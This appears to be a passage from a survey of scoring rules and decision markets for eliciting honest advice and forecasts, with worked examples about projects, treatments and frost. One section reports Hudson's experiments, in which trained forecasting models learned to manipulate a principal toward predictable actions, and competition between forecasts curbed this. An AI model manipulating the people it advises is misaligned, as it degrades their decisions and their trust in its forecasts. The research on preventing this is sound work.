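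Oesterheld and Conitzer read this formula as a sale of shares. Each share pays the expert one dollar for every unit of utility the principal gets. An expert who reports μ buys f(μ) shares for a total price of g(μ). They show that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling shares to the expert at prices that rise as the expert buys more.

For example, suppose a share pays 1 if the chosen project makes a profit and 0 if it doesn't, and an expert who holds x shares can buy a little more at a price of x per share. The expert keeps buying until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth. The table uses the last expert's beliefs about solar and wind.

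| Recommended project | Expected value of a share | Shares bought | Total price | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Solar | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The expert recommends wind because wind shares are worth more. From the number of shares the expert buys, the company can work out the expert's estimate of the chance of profit, which is 0.4. The payment is exactly half the earlier one that combined a reward for success with a Brier penalty.

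The price list must be the same for every recommendation. If the company sold solar shares at a discount, an expert might recommend solar to get the bargain. But the company can choose how many shares to sell at each price. If its bank will lend only to projects with a better than 0.35 chance of profit, the company can offer most of the shares at 0.35, and the expert's purchase will show whether the project qualifies. The number of shares at each price works like the weights on thresholds in Schervish's theorem. The company should also give the expert a few free shares, because an expert that finds every share too expensive would otherwise have no reason to recommend the best project.

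The full theory allows the principal to learn something herself before she acts. Suppose the company will hear whether it has planning permission for a coastal site. The expert gives one recommendation for each answer and forecasts the answer. The company can safely pay for the planning forecast with any strictly proper score, because the expert's recommendations will not affect the planners' decision.

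Hudson objects that rewarding the adviser by results requires the principal to specify her utility function, which is often difficult. The method can also fail if the recommended action changes what she wants or whether she reports her utility honestly. But she only has to judge the outcome that occurs, rather than assign a value to every outcome in advance. A principal who chooses from forecasts must compare lists of probabilities for every action, and an adviser may find it easier to make a long list look attractive than to make a bad result look good. Neither method protects the principal if the adviser can corrupt her judgement.

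### Why no adviser should profit from failure

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the same limits apply to each expert when there are several. They assume that the others' reports don't rule out any belief that an expert might hold about the actions. A mechanism that reliably leads to the best action must then pay each expert by a proper decision scoring rule. The number of shares in the formula can never be negative, so no expert can be allowed to short-sell the project and earn more when it does badly.

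Ordinary prediction markets allow such bets because traders are not supposed to affect the outcome. But a trader whose report helps to choose the project can affect the outcome. If it has sold short 0.1 shares in whatever the company builds, it expects to lose 0.04 on wind and only 0.033 on solar, so it does better by persuading the company to build solar.

The company also cannot pay experts for how much they change its mind, though being able to do so is one of the attractions of a prediction market. Suppose an expert's evidence could either confirm that wind, already the favourite, has a 0.6 chance of profit, or reveal that solar, which everybody had dismissed, has a 0.6 chance and wind only 0.2. The second discovery is much more useful, but the expert must expect the same payment for both, because the recommended project has a 0.6 chance of profit in each case. The only way Oesterheld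 and Conitzer see to reward useful experts more is to decide in advance what each expert's evidence is likely to be worth and offer shares in proportion.

### Paying one adviser to choose and another to forecast

A second predictor can supply the full forecast that the first cannot safely be rewarded for giving. Oesterheld has proposed asking one predictor for a recommendation and rewarding it in proportion to the resulting utility. The second predictor then forecasts what will happen if the principal follows that recommendation, and is rewarded by a strictly proper scoring rule. Ordinary forecast scoring works for the second predictor because it cannot affect the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a similar arrangement in an example where the first predictor sometimes knows the best action for certain.

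The two predictors can have different information and still do best by being honest, but the second predictor's information does not improve the decision. If the second predictor gives a forecast for every action before the first makes its recommendation, its information can help, but it can then influence the choice and may have a reason to mislead.

The principal must also avoid using the forecast to veto projects. Suppose the company drops any project with a forecast chance of profit below 0.3, and doesn't score forecasts for dropped projects. If the forecaster receives a Brier penalty and the true chance is 0.4, an honest forecast brings an average penalty of 0.24. The forecaster can avoid the penalty by forecasting 0.2, which stops a project that should have gone ahead. A reward of 1 minus the penalty creates the opposite problem. If the true chance is 0.25, an honest forecast stops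 the project and earns nothing, while a forecast of 0.3 gets the project built and earns 0.81 on average.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids Othman and Sandholm's result by having at least two forecasters compete. Each one predicts the outcome of every action. After the principal acts, each forecaster receives its score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others. These payments add up to zero, so the forecasters as a group gain nothing from an action that is easy to predict.

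In Hudson's main theorem, the principal is optimistic. She judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it and takes the action that looks best. If all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the mechanism is quasi-strictly proper, which means that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that in every equilibrium the principal takes her favourite action and receives accurate forecasts for it.

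The proof starts from the fact that every forecaster expects a score of zero in equilibrium. Suppose two forecasters know the true chances for solar and wind, 1/3 and 2/5. If one says that wind has no chance, an honest rival can get the wind farm built, because the company believes the better forecast. Under the quadratic score, the rival then takes 0.32 from the liar. If one claims that solar has a 0.9 chance, the company builds solar, and an honest rival gains about 0.64. Either way, someone could earn more than zero, so the lie cannot be part of an equilibrium. The expert in the decision market could profit from a lie because it was scored against an old forecast that was already fixed.

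Optimism isn't always necessary. Averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters and a principal who maximises expected utility, but it can fail with three. Suppose all three know that wind has a 0.6 chance and solar 0.55, but all report 0 for wind and 0.55 for solar. Even if one of them switches to 1 for wind and 0 for solar, the average is about 0.33 for wind and 0.37 for solar. The company still builds solar, so no forecaster can gain by telling the truth about wind. Hudson shows that the problem disappears if forecasters can coordinate or if the principal sometimes leaves one of them out of the average at random.

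Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can be quasi-strictly proper only if it is zero-sum. A rule that sells shares is exempt from this requirement because it treats good and bad outcomes differently.

The assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities is a serious limitation. Suppose solar has a 0.5 chance of success, and only forecaster A sees a survey of the wind site. Two surveys in three are good and raise wind's chance to 0.8, and the rest lower it to 0.2. Without the survey, forecaster B says 0.6. If the survey is bad and A honestly says 0.2, the average is 0.4, the company builds solar, and A earns nothing. If A instead says 0.45, the average rises to 0.525 and the company builds wind. A's forecast is still closer to the truth than B's, so A expects to gain about 0.2. A therefore benefits from steering the company towards a wind farm that will probably fail, because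 A knows more than B about wind. An optimistic company would make the same mistake even if A were honest, because it would act on B's forecast of 0.6.

Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The training let models learn how their forecasts affected the principal's choice. Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions the principal chose, because they steered her towards predictable ones. But after early progress, their accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the principal's utility levelled off. With a zero-sum objective, accuracy and utility both kept improving.

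In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced this behaviour faster and further than removing the incentive to manipulate. This is encouraging, but the competing forecasts came from a single model or copies of it, so we learn little from the experiments about rivals with different evidence. Hudson leaves both that case and more realistic environments to future work.

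Competition can also do harm when one of the competitors makes the decision. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a government that chooses policies and an opposition that recommends alternatives. One side knows everything the other knows and more, but the public sees only the results of the government's choices. The public scores each round and judges the two sides by the average score, and each side cares only about winning that judgement.

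If both sides choose at the same time, some scoring test of this kind can identify the better-informed side in the long run. If one side responds to the other, no scoring test can do so in general. Even in the first case, when there are two available actions, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half the welfare that the best decisions would produce. Choosing at random already achieves half. Real governments presumably care about more than winning, so the actual loss of welfare may be smaller, but the result is a reason to reward a decision maker for the outcomes she obtains rather than for outperforming her adviser.

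## How can advice be scored when it was not followed?

Suppose the adviser says "treat", the doctor decides against it and the patient stays ill. The decision-value score can't be calculated because nobody will know whether the drug would have cured the patient. Using the untreated result instead rewards bad advice when the doctor follows the adviser less than a third of the time.

Ignoring the cases where the doctor rejected the advice doesn't work either. Suppose she always accepts "do not treat" but accepts "treat" only 40 per cent of the time, and the adviser receives a score equal to the value of its recommendation when she accepts it and zero when she doesn't. "Treat" then scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 on average and "do not treat" scores 0.3. The adviser therefore recommends against a drug that triples the patient's chance of recovery, because its score depends partly on whether the doctor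 follows the advice.

### Letting chance decide

The doctor can remove this bias if she lets chance settle the decision and knows the odds. Let d be the probability that she takes the recommended action, and X what the action turns out to be worth if she takes it. She pays the adviser X/d if she takes it and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is

d × V(a)/d = V(a),

which is what the recommended action is worth on average. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting.

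Suppose the adviser recommends treatment for all 100 patients, and the doctor tosses a coin for each to decide whether to follow the advice. Of the 50 who take the drug, 45 recover, and the adviser scores 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for each, which is the value of the outcome divided by the probability of treatment. The other 5 stay ill, and the adviser scores −0.2/0.5 = −0.4 for each. The adviser scores 0 for each of the 50 untreated patients. The average score is (72 − 2)/100 = 0.7, which is also the average value of treating all 100 patients at the same recovery rate.

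The average payment stays at 0.7 however rarely the doctor treats, but individual payments vary more as treatment becomes rarer. Their variance is (the average of X²)/d − V(a)², which here is 0.58/d − 0.49. The last column of the table shows how many patients are needed to reduce the typical error in the average payment to 0.1.

| Chance of treatment, d | Payment if a treated patient recovers | Average payment | Standard deviation | Patients needed |
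|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.7 | 2.30 | 531 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 0.7 | 7.58 | 5,751 |

The doctor can reduce the noise by fixing a reference value b in advance that is a good guess at X. She scores the recommendation as b when she doesn't take the recommended action, and as b + (X − b)/d when she does. The average score is still V(a) for any b, though a bad guess can add noise. With b = 0.7 and a one-in-ten chance of treatment, she needs 90 patients instead of 531.

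The doctor's probability of following the advice may depend on what the advice is, as long as she divides by the probability she actually used. Suppose she follows "treat" with probability 0.9 and "do not treat" with probability 0.2. The expected payments are still 0.7 and 0.3, so the adviser keeps its full margin of 0.4 even though she usually ignores "do not treat".

### Why forecasts need every action to have a chance

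Scoring a recommendation requires only that the recommended action have a positive probability of being taken, which is a weaker requirement than for scoring forecasts for every action. A principal who always follows the advice meets this condition with d = 1, and the payment is then a share of the realised value.

Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can strictly reward honest forecasts for all actions if and only if its decision rule has full support, meaning that every action has a positive probability of being chosen whatever the final forecasts are. To see why this is necessary, suppose that some action has no chance of being chosen and two experts disagree only about that action. Neither will see its result, so any given report has the same expected payment for both, and honest reporting can't be strictly best for both.

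Full support is also sufficient. The principal takes any strictly proper score for the chosen action's forecast and divides it by the probability of choosing that action. The probabilities cancel in expectation, so the expert's expected payment is the sum of what it would expect from a separate prediction market on each action. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, had already shown that full support is enough for a single expert, but they did not fully settle when it is necessary.

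In the solar and wind example, the last expert gained by falsely claiming that wind had no chance of profit. Suppose the company now builds the project with the better forecast with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, and divides each payment by the probability of the project it built. If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3, it expects to be paid 2/9 whichever project has the better forecast. Lying about wind lowers its expected payment by 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, leaving an expected loss of about 0.10.

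Randomising the choice of action gives traders a reason to report honestly only if the scores are weighted correctly. Chen and Kash describe a market that chooses between two actions in proportion to their forecast chances of success, with a payment rule under which a lone expert would report honestly. A trader who agrees with the current forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7 still does best by changing both to 0.75, for an expected gain of 0.005. The next trader has no reason to change them back, and the principal can no longer tell which action is better. This happens because the trader's payment subtracts the score of the previous forecast, and the expected size of that score depends on which action the trader makes more likely. Dividing by the final probabilities, as in Chen and colleagues' construction, removes this dependence.

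The experts don't have to know those probabilities in advance. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), they only need to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

### What randomising costs the principal

The drawback is that the principal sometimes takes an action she believes is worse. Withholding the drug from one patient in 20 reduces the average value per patient by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The company that builds solar one time in 20 lowers its chance of profit by only a third of a percentage point, because the two projects are nearly equally good.

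The principal can reduce this cost by giving the worse action a lower probability, but the payments then grow. If the company builds solar, it multiplies the expert's score by 20, so the expert receives 13.3 if solar makes a loss and owes 13.3 if it makes a profit. Chen and colleagues prove that the principal's worst-case loss has no upper limit if the probability of some action can be arbitrarily close to zero.

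The expected payment to experts doesn't depend on the probabilities with which the principal chooses each action, so a risk-neutral principal should favour the best action as strongly as her budget allows. She must choose each other action with a probability of at least the largest payment she could owe for it before weighting, divided by her budget. If the market opened at the forecasts that the last expert started from, the largest such payment for solar is 2/3, so a company that can afford to pay 5 must build solar with probability at least 2/15.

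The principal must also keep her promise to follow the lottery. Once she has heard that one developer is faster than another, she has every reason to hire the faster one regardless of the lottery. Chen and colleagues call the promise "simply not credible behavior". A doctor has an even better reason to break it, since following the lottery could mean withholding a drug that she believes would help her patient.

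Simulations can help show how much is lost without the lottery. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated simple learning agents that each had part of the evidence about two urns. With randomised choice and weighted payments, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the principal always chose the option with the best forecast, they learned to manipulate the forecasts, yet the decisions were often surprisingly good. The theorem shows that honest forecasting can't be guaranteed without a lottery, but a market without one may still choose well.

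### Scoring against something the principal sees anyway

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the lottery by scoring experts against a proxy, which is evidence that the principal will see no matter what she decides. In the paper's example, a company must choose which of two product lines to manufacture. The principal has a noisy signal about one of them, perhaps from a small trial, and so do the experts. The experts take turns forecasting her signal. She pays each one for improving on the previous forecast, combines the final forecasts with her signal, and chooses the product more likely to succeed. Her choice does not affect anyone's pay, so she can always take the best action.

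In the simulations, a signal is favourable with probability 2/3 for a product that will succeed and 1/3 for one that will fail. An expert who thinks that success has probability p should therefore forecast a favourable signal with probability

2/3 × p + 1/3 × (1 − p) = 1/3 + p/3.

An expert who starts from even odds and sees one favourable signal puts the chance that the product succeeds at p = 2/3. The expert should forecast 5/9, the chance that the principal's signal is favourable. Wang and Pfeiffer's worked example instead gives 0.67, which is the chance that the product succeeds.

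The formula also shows that a noisy proxy weakens the incentive. An expert who misstates p by 0.3 changes the forecast of the signal by only 0.1. Under the single-probability Brier score, this raises the expected penalty by 0.01, compared with 0.09 if the principal could score the stated p against the product's success.

The method requires the proxy to be related to success, and the experts' signals to be independent of the principal's, given the product's true quality. The principal must reveal her signal honestly, even though lying might save her money, and nobody may leak it to the experts. An expert who knows something that affects success but not the signal has no reason to mention it. For example, if the principal's signal comes from a test of the product's quality, her payments won't reward an expert for knowing that a rival is about to cut its prices.

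A principal with no signal of her own can get one from an expert. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one expert a share of the profit in return for a signal, which then serves as the proxy for scoring the others. That expert must not take part in the forecasting or collude with those who do. The principal can instead ask two experts for their signals and reward them for agreeing, with a correction based on earlier tasks so that they earn nothing by always giving the same answer. This lets her pay them before any product reaches the market.

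Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the version in which the principal has her own signal, with three experts. After about 5 million rounds of learning, her decisions were as good as those of a Bayesian calculation that used everybody's signals. No company makes 5 million similar decisions, so the result confirms that the incentives favour good decisions but is weak evidence of how people would respond to them.

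### Estimates from past decisions

A doctor who won't randomise may still have records of earlier patients whom she treated differently for other reasons. She can use the same weights if she can work out how likely each patient was to be treated. Suppose half of 1,000 past patients had a mild form of the illness, and she treated 10 per cent of the mild cases and 90 per cent of the severe ones.

| Patients | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered |
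|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 50 | 450 | 270 |
| Severe | 450 | 360 | 50 | 0 |

In total, 82 per cent of treated patients recovered and 54 per cent of untreated ones. After subtracting the drug's cost of 0.2, treatment looks only 0.08 better than no treatment. But most of the treated patients were severe cases. Weighting each recovery by the inverse of its probability of treatment gives

(50/0.1 + 360/0.9)/1,000 = 0.9

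for treatment and, in the same way, (270/0.9 + 0/0.1)/1,000 = 0.3 for no treatment. The true advantage of 0.4 reappears.

This works only if the records include everything that both influenced the doctor and affected recovery. Suppose she now treats every severe case and no mild ones, whatever the adviser says, and doesn't record which cases are severe. The records show that she treats half her patients, so an analyst would divide by 0.5. "Treat" would score the average value among severe cases, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and "do not treat" would score the average among mild cases, which is also 0.6. The adviser's margin disappears, and more records of the same kind would not restore it.

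Even if the doctor did record severity, the weights could not correct these data, because the doctor treated every severe case and no mild ones. Bail judges create a similar gap if they jail every defendant of a certain kind, because their records then contain no evidence about what such defendants would do if released.

A further problem arises if the principal pays the adviser the historical average for patients of the same type. That average doesn't depend on what happens to the present patient, so the adviser has no reason to use anything it knows about the patient beyond the patient's type. To reward such knowledge, the principal has to score the present patient's own result, which requires knowing the odds behind her decision for that patient.

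### Who knew better, the adviser or the principal?

Sometimes the public wants to know which of two parties is better informed, such as the government and the opposition in Babichenko's model. If each side chose what it thought best, the same public record could arise whichever side knew more, so Babichenko's test makes them compete.

In each round, the decision maker and the adviser choose an action at the same time, and everyone sees the result of the decision maker's choice. Results are always positive. With two actions, the round's score is the result if both chose the same action, and minus the result if they chose different ones. The public picks the decision maker if the long-run average score is zero or more, and the adviser if it is negative.

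For example, suppose one action is worth 3 and the other 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Only the adviser knows which is better, so the decision maker can do no better than toss a coin. The adviser then recommends the worse action. Half the time the decision maker happens to choose the better action, which differs from the recommendation, and the score is −3. The other half, the decision maker chooses the worse action, as recommended, and the score is 1. The average score is −1, and the public correctly picks the adviser.

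If only the decision maker knows, she can choose the good action a quarter of the time and the bad one three-quarters of the time. The average score is then zero whichever action the adviser names, because 1/4 × 3 equals 3/4 × 1, and the public picks the decision maker. For a finite number of rounds T, Babichenko lets her win if the total score is at least −T^(3/4), to allow for bad luck. After 10,000 rounds that threshold is −1,000, while the informed adviser in the first case would have brought the total to about −10,000.

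The test identifies which side is better informed, but only by making the adviser give bad advice and the decision maker choose badly. The decision maker earns an average of 1.5 a round, when she could have earned 3 and would have averaged 2 by tossing a coin.

Other tests of this kind can do better, but with two actions the limit is half the available welfare. Babichenko's proof of that limit uses a safe action worth k and a risky one worth either 1 or k³. If k is 100 and the risky action has no chance of success, it is worth 1 and she should avoid it. If it has a 1 per cent chance, it is worth about 10,000 on average and she should take it. But under any test that identifies the better-informed side, her probability of taking the risk is 1/(1 + L), where L is never negative and changes linearly with the chance of success. L can't fall far enough between chances of 0 and 1 per cent to move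 her from mostly avoiding the risk to mostly taking it. A test that makes her take it at least half the time when it is worth 10,000 also makes her take it almost half the time when it is worth 1.

Advice usually comes before the decision, and no scoring test works in general when one side moves first, because judging who was right requires the results of both actions and the score can depend on only one.

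There is an exception when one action is safe, with a known value, and the adviser speaks first. Suppose the safe action is to reject a project, which is worth 2, and the project is worth 1 or 3. If the decision maker rejects the project, the round scores zero. If she accepts it, the score is the value of the action the adviser didn't recommend minus the value of the one it did. The score is 1 if the adviser said "reject" and the project was worth 3, or "accept" and it was worth 1, and −1 if the adviser was right. A better-informed adviser can keep its average score at or below zero by recommending what it believes is best, and ties now go to the adviser. A better-informed decision maker can win by accepting projects whenever she knows the adviser is wrong, including bad projects that she accepts only to expose the mistake.

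If the decision maker moves first, the exception no longer applies. The adviser may know that the decision maker was wrong to reject a project, but no one will see the result that would prove it.

These results apply when the two sides communicate only by naming actions and never swap roles. Babichenko shows that relaxing either restriction helps. The public could ask both sides to forecast the result of the decision maker's choice and pick the side whose forecasts have the smaller average squared error. It could also let the two sides take turns deciding and compare the results. More general tests can run the contest only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and use the other rounds to reward good results. If a small part of the verdict depends on those results, the decision maker has a reason to choose well in nearly every round. This protects welfare in the long run but introduces a small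 chance of picking the wrong side.

### Should advice be scored as if people had followed it?

All these methods try to estimate what a recommendation would have been worth if the principal had followed it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that designers should judge recommendations by the decisions people make after receiving them. They cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16 of the articles. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite criminal justice studies, including work by Imai and colleagues, in which decision makers made imperfect use of algorithms' predictions.

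Their own experiment shows how the two standards can conflict. Participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, with a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen one was correct. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Either piece of information alone could get 76 per cent of decisions right. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them, but applicants for sales and communications were harder to judge.

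The researchers randomly assigned 1,083 participants to receive no advice or one of four kinds. The "predictive" algorithm recommended what was best for each personality type across all the jobs. The "complementary" algorithm was built on the assumption that people would hire the engineers anyway, and recommended what was best for the other applicants. The two "triage" algorithms gave no recommendation for some types.

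| Advice | Correct decisions (%) | Decisions against the advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | – |
| Predictive | 76.2 | 19.7 |
| Triage | 78.8 | 23.5 |
| Complementary triage | 80.1 | 28.2 |
| Complementary | 81.6 | 25.6 |

If everyone had always followed the advice, no algorithm could have beaten the predictive one, because it made the best possible use of personality type alone. It is also the only faithful adviser of the four that always makes a recommendation. Yet participants did 5.4 percentage points better with the complementary algorithm, even though they rejected its advice more often. A designer who scored each recommendation as if people had followed it would have chosen the wrong algorithm.

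The result depends on people knowing when to ignore the advice. The researchers told participants how the algorithm worked, and the gains were clearer among those who answered every question about it correctly. Of the 961 who received advice, 376 got at least one wrong. Unlike employers, the researchers also knew whether each rejected applicant was good.

Past data can't easily replace such an experiment. With records of outcomes and unassisted decisions, a designer can estimate how well people would do if they followed every recommendation and decided for themselves when the algorithm gave none. McLaughlin and Spiess call this the triage effect. The response effect is the difference made when people depart from that pattern. It is much harder to estimate because people may respond differently to the same recommendation when it comes from a different algorithm.

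An obvious objection to paying advisers for their effect on decisions is that it rewards persuasion. Suppose a doctor follows "treat" half the time and otherwise withholds the drug, and the adviser is paid the value of what she actually does. Its expected payment is 0.5 from "treat" and 0.3 from "do not treat", so it still gives faithful advice. But the expected payment would rise to 0.66 if it could get her to follow "treat" nine times in ten. Either a clear explanation or a frightening one might achieve this, and the payment would be the same.

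When the adviser is right about the patient, either method helps the patient. But pressure can also override what the doctor knows and the adviser doesn't. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model people who suffer an extra loss if they wrongly reject a recommendation, like a judge who fears the consequences of releasing a defendant against an algorithm's advice. Their formula fits the frost example, where the farmer usually protects her crop if the chance of frost is above 30/(30 + 70) = 0.3. If losing the crop after a warning would feel like a further loss of 100, her threshold after a warning falls to 30/200 = 0.15. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of frost at 0.4 and recommends protecting the crop, but she feels a breeze that lowers the chance to 0.2. She should leave the crop unprotected, but she protects it and gives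 up 10 on average. McLaughlin and Spiess find that an algorithm can reduce such losses by making no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, and by less often recommending actions that people are afraid to reject.

An adviser that gains from compliance has no such reason to hold back if it underestimates what the farmer knows. Keeping the two standards separate is therefore safer. The principal can pay the adviser for the value of its recommendation, using a lottery or a proxy where she needs one, so that the adviser gains nothing from being obeyed. The service's designer can then test different wordings and rules for when to stay silent by randomly assigning them to users and comparing the users' decisions.

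## How do effort, private interests and attitudes to risk change the advice?

So far, the adviser in the frost example has had its evidence without effort, gained nothing from the farmer's decision and cared only about its average payment. Few advisers meet all three conditions. Some departures from them do little harm, because they distort the advice only where the wrong choice is slightly worse than the right one, but others can reverse the advice.

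### Is the research worth doing?

Suppose frost comes on one night in five. An adviser that does no research says "leave it" every evening and expects a score of −20. If it could find out for certain whether frost was coming, it would say "protect it" on one night in five, scoring −30, and "leave it" on the others, scoring 0. Its average score would be −6, so perfect information is worth 14.

Now suppose the only available instrument moves the adviser's belief from 0.2 to either 0.1 or 0.28. Both are below 0.3, so the adviser still says "leave it" every evening and still expects −20. The farmer would do the same thing after every reading, so the instrument adds nothing to the adviser's expected score or to her income. Information raises the expected score only if it can change the recommended action. Perfect information is worth the most, 21, when the prior belief is 0.3.

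An adviser that receives the whole score gains what the farmer gains from better advice, so it does any research that is worth more than it costs. If it receives a share c, it does the research only when c times the research's value covers the cost. With a tenth of the score, it would pay at most 1.4 for information worth 14.

A small share can also lead the adviser to choose the wrong research. Suppose a quick look at the sky costs the adviser 1 and is worth 5, while a full survey costs 6 and is worth 14. The survey is better overall, with a net value of 8 against 4. But an adviser paid half the score would net 7 − 6 = 1 from the survey and 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 from the quick look, so it would choose the quick look. The farmer could fix this by paying the whole score and recovering the money through a lower fixed fee, if the adviser can afford to owe 100 after a missed frost.

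Farmers rarely know every way an adviser might gather evidence. Carroll (2019), in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, studies a principal who knows some of the experiments an expert could run but suspects that there are others. A share of the value gives her a guarantee even then. Suppose she knows of one method, which is worth 14 and costs the adviser 2, and she offers half the score. The adviser can net 5 by using that method. If it chooses a method she has never heard of, it must expect to net at least 5 from that one too, so the method must be worth at least 10, and the farmer's half is at least 5. For a known method with value V and cost k, she keeps at least

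(1 − c)(V − k/c),

before any fixed fee. The guarantee comes from the fact that the adviser can't increase its own gain from research without increasing hers. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition with Worst-Case Guarantees* takes a similar approach with several experts: the 2020 paper shows that paying each of them a fixed fraction of a company's profits limits how far the company can fall short of the best possible result.

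### Payments designed to reward work

If the farmer mainly worries that the forecaster will be lazy, she may do better with a different score. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the proper score that gives a forecaster the most to gain from its work when every payment must lie within a fixed range. Without that limit, scaling up the payments could strengthen the incentive indefinitely.

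For a single yes-or-no event, the expected value of the best score bends only once, at the prior. With a prior of 0.2 and payments between 0 and 100, the farmer could ask whether frost is more or less likely than usual. She would pay 100 for "more likely" if frost occurs, 25 for "less likely" if it doesn't, and nothing otherwise. An adviser that has done no work expects 20 from either answer. The table compares the adviser's gain from three kinds of evidence under this score, the frost score and the single-probability Brier penalty multiplied by 100. All three scores keep payments within a range of 100.

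| What the evidence does to a belief of 0.2 | Gain, frost score | Gain, Brier | Gain, effort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it to 0 or 1 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Moves it to 0.1 or 0.4 | 3.3 | 2 | 8.3 |
| Moves it to 0.1 or 0.28 | 0 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The effort score gives the strongest incentive in every row, including the last, where the farmer pays for evidence she can't use. It also sets the adviser's threshold at 0.2, while hers is 0.3. If she protected the crop whenever the adviser said "more likely than usual", she would expect to lose 5 at a belief of 0.25. She could again add a small strictly proper payment, as Li and colleagues suggest, and use the adviser's exact belief to decide for herself. But an adviser that can choose its instruments would still favour those that move its belief across 0.2 rather than 0.3.

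The effort score is attractive when the adviser can't be made to pay anything. Suppose perfect information costs the adviser 2. The cheapest payments that make the work worthwhile are 10 for a correct frost warning and 2.5 for a correct all-clear, which cost the farmer an average of 4 a night. To keep her own threshold of 0.3, the farmer would have to raise the payment for a correct all-clear to about 4.3, which would raise her average cost to about 5.4.

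The best effort score depends on the prior, which the principal may not know. The quadratic score is then a reasonable compromise. Li and colleagues prove that if the best score, on a scale from 0 to 1, would give the adviser a gain of g, the quadratic score gives at least g². They also prove that no score chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than a constant multiple of g². *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic and logarithmic scores are each optimal for rewarding research in certain settings.

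When a principal asks about many things at once, paying for average accuracy can also give the adviser little reason to do research, a problem Li and colleagues met when grading students' reviews of each other's work. Suppose an adviser reports on ten orchards, frost is as likely as not in each, and an evening's research has a 0.1 probability of settling the question for any given orchard. If the farmer pays 1 for a correct call and averages over the orchards, the research raises the expected payment by only 0.05. If the adviser may choose which orchard counts, it picks one it is sure about whenever it can, and the research raises the expected payment by about 0.33. However, the adviser then has no monetary reason to be careful about the other nine.

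### An adviser who earns commission

Now suppose a fuel merchant pays the adviser 8 whenever the farmer protects her crop on its advice, and she always follows the advice. If c again scales the score, the adviser expects −30c + 8 from "protect it" and −100pc from "leave it". It recommends protection when

p > 0.3 − 8/(100c).

With the full score, the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.22. The adviser gives bad advice only when the score it loses by doing so, c(30 − 100p), is less than 8. The farmer's expected loss from any one recommendation is therefore less than 8/c. The last column of the table gives her average loss if the adviser's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

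| Scale of the score, c | Adviser's threshold | Limit on her loss from one recommendation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None, always "protect it" | 30 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 16 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.292 | 0.8 | 0.003 |

Doubling c halves both the range of beliefs at which the advice is wrong and the worst mistake in that range, so the average loss falls to a quarter. But no finite c removes the distortion completely, because there are always beliefs just below 0.3 at which the two recommendations differ by less than 8.

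Della Penna gives a condition for removing it altogether. If the label is free of leakage, faithful advice is a strict equilibrium when the smallest margin exceeds the most the adviser could gain from changing the decision. In the original example, the smallest margin is 10 and the commission is 8, so the condition holds, and it still holds if the score is scaled by any factor above 8/10. The farmer could lower the factor to about 0.32 and still get faithful advice, because the commission gives the adviser a reason to misreport only on nights when it should say "leave it", and the margin on those nights is about 25. If the adviser could hold any belief, the smallest margin would be zero and no scale would satisfy the condition, although the farmer might be content with an average loss of 0.08.

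Della Penna cautions that raising the stakes works only if the private benefit stays the same. A vendor hoping to win a contract may gain more from the decision as the principal's budget grows, in which case a larger score achieves nothing.

### Deducting the private benefit

The farmer could instead take the 8 back. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls a payment that allows for the expert's own interests a compensation rule. The principal starts with a proper score and subtracts whatever the expert gains from her decision under the outcome that occurs. If S is the score, d her decision and b the expert's private benefit, the expert receives

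S(report, outcome) − b(d, outcome).

The expert also receives b from its own sources, so its total is S and honesty is optimal again. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form. In the frost example, the farmer pays −38 for "protect it" and the merchant receives 8 from its own sources, so the merchant's total is −30 and the threshold returns to 0.3.

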